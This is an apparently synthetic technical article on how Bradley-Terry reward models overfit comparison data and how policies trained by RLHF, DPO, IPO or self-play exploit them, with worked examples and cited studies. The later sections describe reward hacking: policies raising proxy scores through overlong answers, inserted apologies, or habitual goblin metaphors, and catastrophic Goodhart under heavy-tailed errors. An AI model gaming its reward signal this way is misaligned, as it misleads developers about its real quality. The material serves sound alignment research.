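# Reward model overfitting and self-play exploitation in preference-based language model training

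## Training a language model on pairwise comparisons

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Developers first train it to continue text from a very large collection of writing. They then adjust it, in a phase called post-training, so that its responses suit the people who use it. Much of this adjustment relies on comparisons, because most readers can pick the better of two responses. Two readers seldom agree on a score out of ten for a reply's tact or a summary's clarity, and nobody has a formula for either. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT, turns readers' choices into a training signal.

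*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides current post-training into supervised fine-tuning on example responses, preference fine-tuning on comparisons, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Comparisons matter most where a program cannot check the answer, mainly for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

Training on pairwise comparisons has two weaknesses. The reward model predicts people's choices imperfectly, and optimising a language model against it favours responses that the reward model overrates. A language model tuned to beat one opponent may also lose to others.

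### From two responses to a trained policy

Suppose the prompt, x, is "How do I get red wine out of a wool carpet?" The language model being trained is the policy, π, and π(y | x) is the probability that it responds to x with y. Training usually starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, and a frozen copy of that model is the reference policy, π_ref.

The developer samples two responses from the reference policy. Response A is three plain sentences about blotting, cold water and mild detergent. Response B gives the same advice as a numbered list, with some explanation. A labeller reads both and picks B, which adds one row to the dataset containing the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. Most later work copied the training method of OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose reward model training data covered about 33,000 prompts, according to Lambert.

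Preference labels do not have to come from people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the preference data behind the open model OLMo 3. For 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the winner and the loser from the outputs of a pool of 23 open models. Another 125,000 pairs were labelled without a judge, by treating the response from a model with 32 billion parameters as chosen and the response from a model with 0.6 billion as rejected. In both sets, each row records which response won, but not by how much or why.

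To turn rows like these into a score, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams from match results. It gives every response a score r(x, y) and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The symbol ≻ means "wins the comparison with", and σ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance if the gap is 1, 88% if it is 2, and 98% if it is 4. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so the scores have no natural zero.

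The Bradley-Terry formula rests on assumptions that its users rarely state. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, list them for human labels: each response has one fixed underlying value, each annotator perceives that value with a personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a logistic distribution. They also note that in reward modelling a response usually appears in only one comparison. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between competing chatbots, 130 models had met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. With one comparison per response, N responses provide only N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores would take on the order of N log N.

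So nobody estimates the scores one by one. The developer trains a neural network, the reward model, to compute a score from the text of the prompt and the response. The network is typically a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number at the last token. Its score for a new response is therefore a generalisation from other responses, which makes it useful and also makes it fallible. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the observed choices. For one comparison that is

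loss = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

If the network scores the two responses equally, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2 and rises to 2.13 when it trails by 2. The loss never reaches zero, and widening the chosen response's lead always lowers it, which can contribute to overfitting. Lambert reports that training usually makes only one pass through the data to guard against overfitting.

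With the reward model in place, the developer trains the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, equal to β times the KL divergence. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses from π, measured in nats. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's responses similar to those on which the reward model is accurate, and it keeps them varied when the policy might otherwise collapse to a single high-scoring answer.

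This objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting the formula into the objective gives β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π_opt. The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π_opt, so π_opt maximizes the objective.

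Suppose A and B are the only two responses, the reference policy gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the reward model scores A at 0 and B at 2. With β = 1, A's weight is 0.8 × e⁰ = 0.8 and B's is 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48. Dividing by their sum gives B a probability of 65%, at a KL divergence of 0.47 nats. If the developer halves β, B's probability rises to 93% and the divergence to 1.27 nats. With β = 2, B's probability is 40% and the divergence is 0.11 nats.

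The example also qualifies a claim by Sun and colleagues, who argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. The right order is enough for a developer who samples several responses and keeps the best. Under the penalised objective, the size of the reward gaps also matters. With β = 1, gaps of 2 and 4 both rank B above A, but B's probability is 65% with a gap of 2 and 93% with a gap of 4.

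Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. Developers instead approximate the solution with reinforcement learning. They repeatedly sample responses from the current policy, score them, and adjust the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) optimises the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the closed form to express the reward through the policy: r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. The loss is the same log-likelihood loss as before, with β log(π / π_ref) in place of the score, and the developer can minimise it directly on the policy. In the example, log(0.65/0.2) − log(0.35/0.8) comes to 2, which is the score gap that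 produced the policy. DPO removes a stage from the pipeline but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, and the policy acts as an implicit reward model with errors of its own. The method remains in use, and *Olmo 3* (2025) reports DPO on pairwise data as one of its training stages.

### Proxy and gold

The reward model is a proxy for the gold standard, a judgement that is too slow or too expensive to consult at every training step. Suppose that partway through training the policy produces a new response to the carpet question, a list of fourteen steps, one of which uses chlorine bleach, which destroys wool. If long lists mostly won in the training comparisons, the reward model may score this response above both A and B, and training will then raise its probability. The proxy score rises while the gold score, here a careful reader's judgement, falls. Overoptimisation means optimising a proxy past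 the point where the gold score begins to fall.

Measuring this with people is expensive because tracing a curve takes many labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which served as the gold standard. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They could then score any response with both the gold model and a proxy. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with current models, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons drawn from 1,000 prompts.

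This arrangement makes the gold score exact and easy to compute, but it makes the experiments less realistic. The gold model is itself learned and has its own errors, so these experiments measure how far one model drifts from another. Gao and colleagues also always marked the response with the higher gold score as the winner, whereas human labellers disagree with each other and with themselves. Aouad and colleagues ran their experiments with both noiseless labels and labels drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry formula.

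### The preference game

Giving each response its own score restricts which preferences between pairs a model can represent. A general preference model instead takes the prompt and both responses and returns P(y ≻ y′ | x), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. It only has to be consistent when the responses are swapped, so that P(y ≻ y′ | x) = 1 − P(y′ ≻ y | x). Every Bradley-Terry model is a general preference model, but not every general preference model is a Bradley-Terry model. The clearest exceptions have cyclic preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) suggest building a general preference model by prompting a language model to choose the better of two answers, then refining it on human comparisons.

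Without scores there is no average reward to maximise, but one can still compare policies. The win rate of π over π′ is the probability that a response from π beats a response from π′, averaged over prompts and over both policies' responses:

P(π ≻ π′) = E[P(y ≻ y′ | x)], with y from π and y′ from π′

In the carpet example, the reward model predicts that B beats A 88% of the time, and training with β = 1 raised the probability of B from 20% to 65%. The trained policy's win rate over the reference policy is 67%, well below 88%, because the two policies often give the same response, which counts as half a win.

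Munos and colleagues treat this quantity as the payoff in a game. One player picks π and receives P(π ≻ π′), and the other picks π′ and receives P(π′ ≻ π). The payoffs add up to one, so whatever one player gains, the other loses.

A best response to a given opponent π′ is a policy that does best against it:

BR(π′) = the π that maximises P(π ≻ π′)

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies, each a best response to the other. Since the preference game treats both players alike, one policy can fill both seats:

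π_Nash = the π that maximises the minimum, over all π′, of P(π ≻ π′)

No policy beats π_Nash more than half the time. Rafailov and colleagues note that older work on learning from comparisons calls a policy with this property a von Neumann winner.

Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of this. It is the win rate of the strongest opponent, less one half:

exploitability(π) = (maximum over π′ of P(π′ ≻ π)) − 1/2

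This definition of exploitability agrees with the general one in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is the value a player loses, relative to equilibrium play, when facing a best response. Work on language models often uses the duality gap instead, as *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) does. When both are measured in plain win rates, the duality gap is twice the exploitability.

An example with three responses, D, E and F, shows that the best response to a fixed opponent can differ from the Nash equilibrium. Suppose D beats F 90% of the time, E beats F 80% of the time, and E beats D 60% of the time. Against an opponent that always gives F, the best response is always to give D. But a policy that always gives D loses to E 60% of the time, so its exploitability is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. A policy that always gives E beats F less often, but it wins more than half the time against both D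 and F, so it is the Nash equilibrium and its exploitability is zero. These preferences contain no cycle, since E ranks first, D second and F last, but no Bradley-Terry model can reproduce them. The model would have to score E above D, and E would then have to beat F at least as often as D does.

Practical methods add the KL penalty to the game as well. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, set out the two resulting solutions. Against a fixed opponent μ, the best policy is proportional to

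π_ref(y | x) · exp(P(y ≻ μ | x) / β)

which is the earlier closed form with a win rate in place of the score. At the equilibrium, π itself replaces μ in the exponent, so the policy appears on both sides of the equation and nobody can simply read the answer off. Munos and colleagues prove that exactly one such equilibrium exists. Its guarantee of winning at least half the time then holds only approximately, to the extent that the penalty terms are small.

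Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses the fixed-opponent version as its objective. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* that this objective gives no guarantee against opponents stronger than μ. Self-play aims for the equilibrium instead, by training a policy on comparisons with responses from itself or its earlier versions.

### Three separate failures

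A reward model or preference model overfits when it predicts its training comparisons better than new comparisons from the same source. A developer can detect this before policy training begins by holding out some comparisons and testing the model on them.

Exploitation occurs when training a policy raises the proxy score through responses that the proxy overrates, so the gold score lags behind or drops. Detecting it requires gold judgements of the policy's new responses.

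A policy is fitted to one opponent when it often beats the opponent it trained against but does worse against another. Changing the opponent while keeping the same judge tests for this.

Overfitting and exploitation can each occur without the other. If no policy is optimised against an overfitted reward model, the model does no harm beyond its wrong predictions, and a policy that a heavy penalty keeps close to the reference can do little to exploit the errors. A reward model trained only on comparisons of short responses could do equally well on training and held-out pairs and still be wrong about the fourteen-step list, because no pair in either set resembled it. The two problems often occur together, though. As Aouad and colleagues argue, a proxy based on few comparisons is more susceptible to overoptimisation than one based on many.

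A policy can be fitted to one opponent without either of these. In the example with D, E and F, the preference probabilities were correct by assumption, yet the best response to F still lost to E. At least for a policy free to choose any response, this can happen only when no single score describes the preferences, because if Bradley-Terry holds exactly, the highest-scoring response is the best response to every opponent and is also the equilibrium. Exploitation can occur without any opponent, as it did with the policies of Gao and colleagues, which maximised a score.

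A policy can also reach an exact equilibrium under a learned preference model while exploiting that model's errors. Suppose the model has one entry wrong and gives D a 60% chance of beating E. Under that model, always giving D is the equilibrium, with zero exploitability. Under the true preferences, the same policy loses to E 60% of the time. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) defines the duality gap under the true preferences, while the algorithm has only an imperfect estimate of them. According to its analysis, no algorithm of this type can come close to the true equilibrium when that estimate has a high error, or when the reference policy rarely produces the responses that the equilibrium requires.

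## How a Bradley-Terry reward model overfits its comparison data

Developers fit a reward model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores under which the recorded labels are most probable. Suppose several people compare the same two responses, and the first wins k of n comparisons. If g is its lead in score, the loss summed over the comparisons is −k log σ(g) − (n − k) log σ(−g). The minimum lies where σ(g) = k/n, which gives

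g = log(k / (n − k))

If one response wins nine of ten comparisons against another, the fitted reward gap g is log 9, or about 2.2. If it wins 99 of 100, g is about 4.6. If it wins all ten of ten, no finite g minimizes the loss, because every increase in g lowers the loss a little further.

Unanimous labels are common when each pair has few labels. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first response, which corresponds to a reward gap of log 4, about 1.4. Three labellers all pick the first response with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and all pick the second with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. So they agree about 52% of the time, and when they do, the fitted gap is infinite. Reward modelling usually uses a single label per pair, which makes every pair unanimous. At this level of disagreement, one pair in five is then labelled in favour of the response most people like less.

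If a neural reward model ranks every training pair as the labels do, doubling its output layer's weights doubles the gap between the two scores in each pair and lowers the loss on every pair. A network large enough to memorise its labels can therefore keep reducing its training loss just by scaling up its scores, even though it cannot set each gap separately because all its scores come from the same weights.

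Overfitting raises the loss on new labels. For the pair with an 80% preference, the expected loss is 0.50 at the correct gap of 1.4, 0.69 at a gap of zero, and 1.01 at a gap of 5. At a gap of 5, the model still ranks the pair correctly, so its accuracy has not changed, but its predicted probabilities are worse than those of a model that scores all responses equally.

### Responses with few comparisons

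*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) traces overfitting to uneven coverage of response pairs. In its example, three responses have true scores of 1, 0 and 0, so the first should beat either of the others 73% of the time. The dataset compares the first with the second 1,000 times, enough to estimate the gap between their scores well, but compares the first with the third only once. If the third response wins that comparison, which has a 27% chance of happening, maximum likelihood places it infinitely far above the first. A policy that maximises the fitted score then always gives the third response.

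A theorem shows that for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, there is a three-response problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the expected loss of the fitted model exceeds that of the true scores by an arbitrarily large amount. In the proof, the rare pair has a 1/n chance of appearing at each of n draws. It appears exactly once about 37% of the time, and the worse response wins 27% of those single comparisons, so the probability of both happening is roughly 0.1. A larger dataset doesn't help because the pair's chance of appearing at each draw falls as n grows. If the sampling probabilities stay fixed and Bradley-Terry holds, the fitted scores converge to the true ones as the dataset grows.

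The same analysis suggests why developers usually stop after one pass. If all scores start equal, a single gradient step changes each response's score in proportion to its wins minus its losses. Suppose the first response wins 731 of its thousand comparisons with the second and loses its only comparison with the third. Its net count is 461, the second's is −462 and the third's is 1, so the first still ranks highest despite the one stray label. This protection depends on responses appearing in many comparisons. In most language model data each response appears once and has a net count of 1 or −1, so any protection has to come from features that many responses share.

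Zhu and colleagues also measured overfitting in neural reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They trained these on comparisons labelled by a 6-billion-parameter model, with each label sampled using the probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward models began to overfit after one to two passes through the data. Because the labels followed Bradley-Terry by construction, the overfitting cannot be explained by preferences that depart from it.

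### DPO and the finite target of IPO

DPO has no separate reward model, but it has the same problem. Its score gap is βh, where h measures how far training has shifted the odds between the winner y_w and the loser y_l:

h = log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that an infinite reward gap forces the losing response's probability to zero for any β. The KL penalty cannot prevent this because it stays finite even when the policy abandons a response. In the carpet example, where the reference policy gives B a probability of 20%, moving all probability to B produces a KL divergence of 1.61 nats, and no finite multiple of that offsets an infinite reward. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) also attributes the problem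 to DPO's unbounded implicit reward, which can dominate the KL term.

A separate reward model trained to its exact optimum would lead to the same policy as DPO. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is more robust in practice because developers leave the reward model underfitted, so the differences in reward between responses stay finite and the KL penalty remains effective. Calandriello and colleagues likewise say that dropping the reward model removes a source of regularisation. The results of Zhu and colleagues show how much this advantage depends on stopping reward model training in time. Developers can also stop DPO training early, so the two methods differ only in degree.

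IPO changes the objective instead. When Bradley-Terry holds, RLHF and DPO both maximise the average of log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of winning a comparison. On that scale, going from 98% to 99% is worth as much as going from 50% to 67%, and reaching 100% is worth infinitely much. IPO maximises p itself, which cannot exceed one. Its loss for one comparison is

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

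The factor of one half comes from counting each pair in both orders. The target for h is 1/β when the winner comes first and zero when the loser does, so the midpoint, 1/(2β), minimizes the combined loss. DPO's loss keeps falling as h grows, whereas IPO's loss rises again once h passes 1/(2β).

Suppose B wins every recorded comparison with A. At its exact optimum, DPO gives B a probability of 100% for any β. IPO gives B 29% with β = 1, 40% with β = 0.5 and 97% with β = 0.1. (The two methods need different values of β, since a win rate varies only between zero and one.)

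IPO limits the effect of a misleading sample but doesn't remove it. If 80% of a large number of labels favour one response, minimising the squared error averages the targets, and h settles at 0.6/(2β). If the same pair has only three labels and all of them favour that response, h settles at 1/(2β), about 1.7 times as large as it should be. This is a large error, but the KL penalty still has some effect.

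The finite target can also leave a pair ranked wrongly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that this happens to a policy with zero IPO loss if the reference policy favours the loser by more than 1/(2β) in log probability. The carpet example with β = 0.5 meets this condition, so B remains less likely than A even though it always wins. Whether this counts as a failure depends on how much the developer trusts the reference policy relative to the labels.

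*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) raises a different objection to IPO that also applies to DPO. The loss controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. If training divides both by a thousand, h does not change, and the lost probability goes to responses that no labeller has seen. Azar and colleagues compared IPO with DPO on simple bandit problems, where a policy chooses among a few fixed options, so their experiments give little evidence of how often this happens in a language model.

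### Scores depend on the choice of comparisons

The errors so far come from having too few labels. If Bradley-Terry does not describe the preferences, the fitted model also has an error that unlimited data cannot remove. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting scores reproduce each response's average win rate against the responses sampled for comparison. So when no set of scores reproduces every pairwise preference, changing how responses are sampled can change the scores.

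Responses D, E and F from the earlier example show how large the effect can be. E beats D 60% of the time, but D beats F more often than E does. If the developer samples the three equally often, the fitted scores are about 1.66 for D, 1.82 for E and 0 for F, and the model predicts that E beats D 54% of the time. If F instead makes up 80% of the samples, and D and E 10% each, D's average win rate is 81% and E's is 75%, because most of their comparisons are with F. The fitted scores become 1.95 for D and 1.55 for E, and the model predicts that D beats E 60% of the time, although the true rate is 40%.

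The model would do equally well on new comparisons from the same source, so this is not overfitting in the strict sense. It matters when the policy changes. In multi-round RLHF, each round's comparisons come from a different policy, and Munos and colleagues conclude that the reward model must be completely refitted each time. They expect a general preference model to depend much less on how the pairs were sampled, because it estimates each pair's preference probability directly. With limited data, it is still less accurate on pairs that the dataset rarely covers.

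Replacing Bradley-Terry with IPO does not remove the dependence on sampling. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes the IPO optimum as an explicit function of the preferences, the sampling distribution and the reference policy. In the example where F dominates the samples, if β = 0.1 and the reference policy favours neither D nor E, the IPO policy produces D 1.8 times as often as E, although most people prefer E.

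### Length and other shortcuts

Length is one of the easiest features for a reward model to detect among those that many responses share. Suppose the longer response wins 65% of the training comparisons, perhaps because longer answers more often contain the missing step. A model that uses only length can score the longer response 0.62 higher, which lowers its loss from 0.69 to 0.65. Training reinforces this whether or not length causes the preference. If length predicts preference equally well in the held-out comparisons, testing on them will not expose the model's reliance on it.

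The labelling method can also add shortcuts. In half of the OLMo 3 pairs, the chosen response comes from the larger of two models. Any consistent difference in formatting or phrasing between the two models then predicts the label as well as quality does.

Recent benchmark results are consistent with reliance on such cues, though they don't isolate length. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) reports the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model on RM-Bench, which tests reward models on subtle differences and style. The model picked the better response in 96% of safety pairs, 69% of chat pairs, 62% of maths pairs and 53% of code pairs (guessing would give 50% in each category). A language model prompted to act as a judge reached only 54% on code, so the Bradley-Terry assumption is probably not the main difficulty there.

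### Remedies that limit the fitted gap

Label smoothing is the simplest way to keep gaps finite. The developer trains the model towards a probability of 1 − ε for the recorded winner, rather than 1. With ε = 0.1, the best gap for a single label is log 9, about 2.2. But smoothing also shrinks the gap for pairs whose preferences the data already measures well. If 80% of a thousand labels for a pair favour one response, the smoothed target is 74%, and the gap falls from 1.4 to 1.0.

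A more selective approach subtracts a margin of uncertainty from the score of each rarely compared response. The method has a guarantee when scores are bounded and the best response appears often enough. But an infinite score remains infinite after subtracting a finite margin, and in a small simulation by Zhu and colleagues, the method overfitted much as plain maximum likelihood did.

The paper's method, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels during training. After each pass, the new label is a weighted average of the old label and the model's current prediction. In the paper's network experiments, the prediction had a weight of 0.7. If the model gives the recorded winner a 60% chance, the label falls from 1 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72, and the score gap that minimizes the loss for that pair falls from infinity to about 0.9. For frequently compared pairs, the model's predictions approach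 the observed win rate before the labels change much, while for rare pairs the labels drift towards one half before the scores change much.

The method depends on when training stops. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in their continuous-time model, the only stationary point has a score gap of zero and a label of one half, so training to convergence would erase every preference. Their guarantee applies after the scores have had time to settle and while the labels have barely changed. In the network experiments, they used a separate validation set to restore the best checkpoint after each pass. With smoothing, the loss kept falling, while ordinary training overfitted. A policy trained on the smoothed model also avoided the fall in gold score that the ordinary model produced.

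Smoothing labels towards the model's own predictions may also entrench a shortcut. Suppose a model that has learned to favour length gives aShorter, preferred response a 30% chance of winning. The label drops from 1 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, which is almost a tie, so the comparison does much less to correct the model. Zhu and colleagues attribute overfitting to variance in the labels and allow that bias may also contribute, but their method addresses only the variance.

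Hong and colleagues use a Bayesian objective. Their reward model reads N example comparisons before it scores a response, so that users can change its criteria without retraining. It gives each response a score and a measure of confidence. For each pair, these outputs define a Beta distribution, a standard distribution over probabilities, for the chance z that the recorded winner wins. Training minimises

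−E[log z] + λ · KL(Beta ‖ uniform)

The KL term here penalises distance from a uniform prior over win probabilities and has nothing to do with the reference policy. Hong and colleagues prove that this loss has a single finite optimum, where the mean of z is

(1 + 1/λ) / (2 + 1/λ)

With λ = 1 the mean is 2/3, which is what Bayes' rule gives for one win and a uniform prior. With λ = 0.1 the mean is 11/12, which is what the same prior gives after ten wins and no losses, and the reward gap is 2.4. Label smoothing with ε = 1/12 would give the same gap. In the main version the weight is λ/N, where N is the number of examples, so the limit on the gap loosens as N grows. With λ = 0.1 and 16 examples, the gap rises to 5.1.

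The theorem assumes a positive penalty weight, a prior with positive parameters and a finite number of examples. It treats one comparison at a time and lets the mean and the concentration of the Beta distribution take any value, whereas a real network produces both from shared weights. It also does not require the label to be correct. If the wrong response won, the optimum is 11/12 in favour of that response. Hong and colleagues say the result guarantees prevention of overoptimisation, but it limits confidence about a training comparison and does not bound the error in the scores of new responses that a policy might find.

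Their experiments mainly measure how well the model follows its examples. They reversed a fraction of the example comparisons and checked whether the model reversed its choices on the same fraction of held-out pairs. With 32 examples from a safety dataset, the average discrepancy was 0.26 for a Bradley-Terry model trained with examples, 0.25 for the Bayesian model without the KL penalty, 0.14 with a fixed penalty weight and 0.10 with a decreasing weight. The improvement therefore comes from the penalty, not from the Beta distribution alone. On RM-Bench, average accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, compared with 70.2% for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model without examples.

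Hong and colleagues also used the reward models to train a policy on mathematics. The policy solved 53.8% of a set of test problems when trained with the Bayesian model at λ = 0.1, 50.2% at λ = 0.5, and 51.4% with the Bradley-Terry model. The Bradley-Terry model was a different, larger network, so these differences don't isolate the effect of the objective. The reward models were also trained for only one pass, which is about where ordinary overfitting begins. The experiments therefore don't show whether the penalty would still work over many passes, or whether it delays the fall in the gold score.

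### Whether the order of responses is enough

Under a KL penalty, inflated gaps can do harm even when the order of responses is right, because the size of the gap matters too, as in the carpet example. Sun and colleagues' argument that only the order matters therefore doesn't hold in this setting. In the extreme case, an infinite gap in the right direction eliminates the losing response, even if 20% of people prefer it.

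An example from Munos and colleagues shows that the order of the scores can be insufficient for choosing a policy, even when Bradley-Terry holds exactly. Three responses have scores of 0, log 9 and log 2, and every permitted policy must give the first response twice the probability of the second. Mixing the first two in that ratio gives an average score of 0.73, while always giving the third scores 0.69, so maximising the average score selects the mixture. Yet the third response beats the mixture 50.5% of the time. If the second response's score were 2.0 instead of log 9 (about 2.2), the order would be the same, but always giving the third response would have the higher average. A KL penalty can act as a soft version of this constraint on the policy's probabilities.

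The argument also assumes that the fitted order is correct. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural Bradley-Terry model's predictions approach the true probabilities as the number of comparisons grows, provided that Bradley-Terry holds, the true reward is sufficiently smooth and training comes close enough to the minimum of the loss. Because ordinary KL divergence can be infinite, they measure the error with a truncated version that caps the penalty for any one badly wrong probability. This measure therefore understates how wrong overconfident predictions are. When Bradley-Terry fails, as with D, E and F, the model can reverse the order of the two best responses no matter how many labels it has.

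## How the policy exploits a fitted reward model

A fitted reward model overrates some responses and underrates others. These errors may cancel out when averaged over all of the reference policy's responses, but they don't when a developer uses the scores to choose among responses, because a response can score highly either by being good or by being overrated.

### Selection on error

Write a response's proxy score as its gold score plus an error. Suppose that, over the reference policy's responses to a prompt, gold scores and errors are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. The proxy is then right on average. But the responses with a proxy score of 3 have an average gold score of only 1.5, and error accounts for the rest. Gao and colleagues prove the general rule for independent normal scores and errors. When both have mean zero, it is

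E[gold | proxy = s] = s · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimise against a proxy. The developer samples n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With n = 10 in this example, the response kept has an average proxy score of 2.18 and an average gold score of 1.09. Raising n to 1,000 increases the averages to 4.58 and 2.29, which roughly doubles both the gold score and the amount by which the proxy score exceeds it.

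Independent normal error therefore wastes part of the optimisation but never makes the result worse. A fall in the gold score, like the one Gao and colleagues found in their experiments, must have another cause.

### Responses the proxy never saw

The most likely cause is that stronger optimisation reaches responses unlike those in the training comparisons. Suppose the reference policy writes a certain kind of response once in 10,000 samples. A dataset with two responses per prompt contains about one such response for every 5,000 prompts, so the reward model learns almost nothing about it. Best-of-n sampling with n = 10,000 finds at least one for 63% of prompts, and if the reward model overrates that kind of response, it will often be selected. Reinforcement learning can make responses common that the reference policy would almost never write, because each update starts from the policy that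 the previous update produced.

Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that has learned to favour longer answers and may keep favouring them at lengths where they are no longer better. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. They expect this kind of extrapolation, more than random noise, to explain most of the fall in gold score.

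They also list the answers that best-of-n sampling chose for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole answer higher than "A sponge", though few people would agree. The gold score changes erratically with n on a single question, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

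*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a reward model that placed a long, step-by-step response to a mathematics question in the 99.8th percentile of all the responses it scored, even though the answer was wrong and the response ignored the required format. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. A policy can add an apology to almost any response, so it can easily raise its score without answering better.

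OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a commercial example. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI traced part of the habit to training for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, where a reward signal had accidentally favoured such metaphors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT's output. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other modes.

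The reward signal in that case may not have been a Bradley-Terry model, but the mechanism doesn't depend on how the reward went wrong. The case also shows that a mild exploit can be hard to notice. OpenAI says that no evaluation score collapsed and no training metric spiked, and a single goblin in an answer could seem charming.

### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

The KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy among responses that the proxy scores accurately. Whether it can do so depends partly on how common very large scoring errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

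Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty can fail completely when errors make the proxy score heavy-tailed. A policy can then reach any average proxy score while its KL divergence from the reference policy stays arbitrarily close to zero. To raise the average by about c or more, the policy gives responses scoring above a high threshold t a total probability of c/t. This adds at most about (c/t) · log(1/q) to the KL divergence, where q is the reference policy's probability of exceeding t. Under a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the added divergence approaches zero as t increases.

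Suppose, as an invented example, that the reward model's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1. A policy that raises the probability of errors above 100 to 1% gains about 1.5 in average proxy score, at a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. A policy that raises the probability of errors above 10,000 to 0.01% gains the same amount at a divergence of 0.002 nats. If the errors were normal with variance one, a gain of 1.5 would require a divergence of at least 1.13 nats.

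In the second case the policy behaves like the reference policy 99.99% of the time, so if gold scores are light-tailed, its average gold score barely differs from the reference policy's, even though its proxy score is high. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Training won't necessarily find such a policy, and they think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence both grow. Bounding the reward would prevent catastrophic Goodhart, but a bound introduces its own errors when the true value of outcomes is heavy-tailed, as with a trading system's profits.

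Light-tailed errors are far less dangerous if they are independent of the gold score. If such an independent error has a tail thinner than any exponential, as a normal distribution does, and gold scores have no upper limit, then selecting responses with ever higher proxy scores raises the average gold score without limit.

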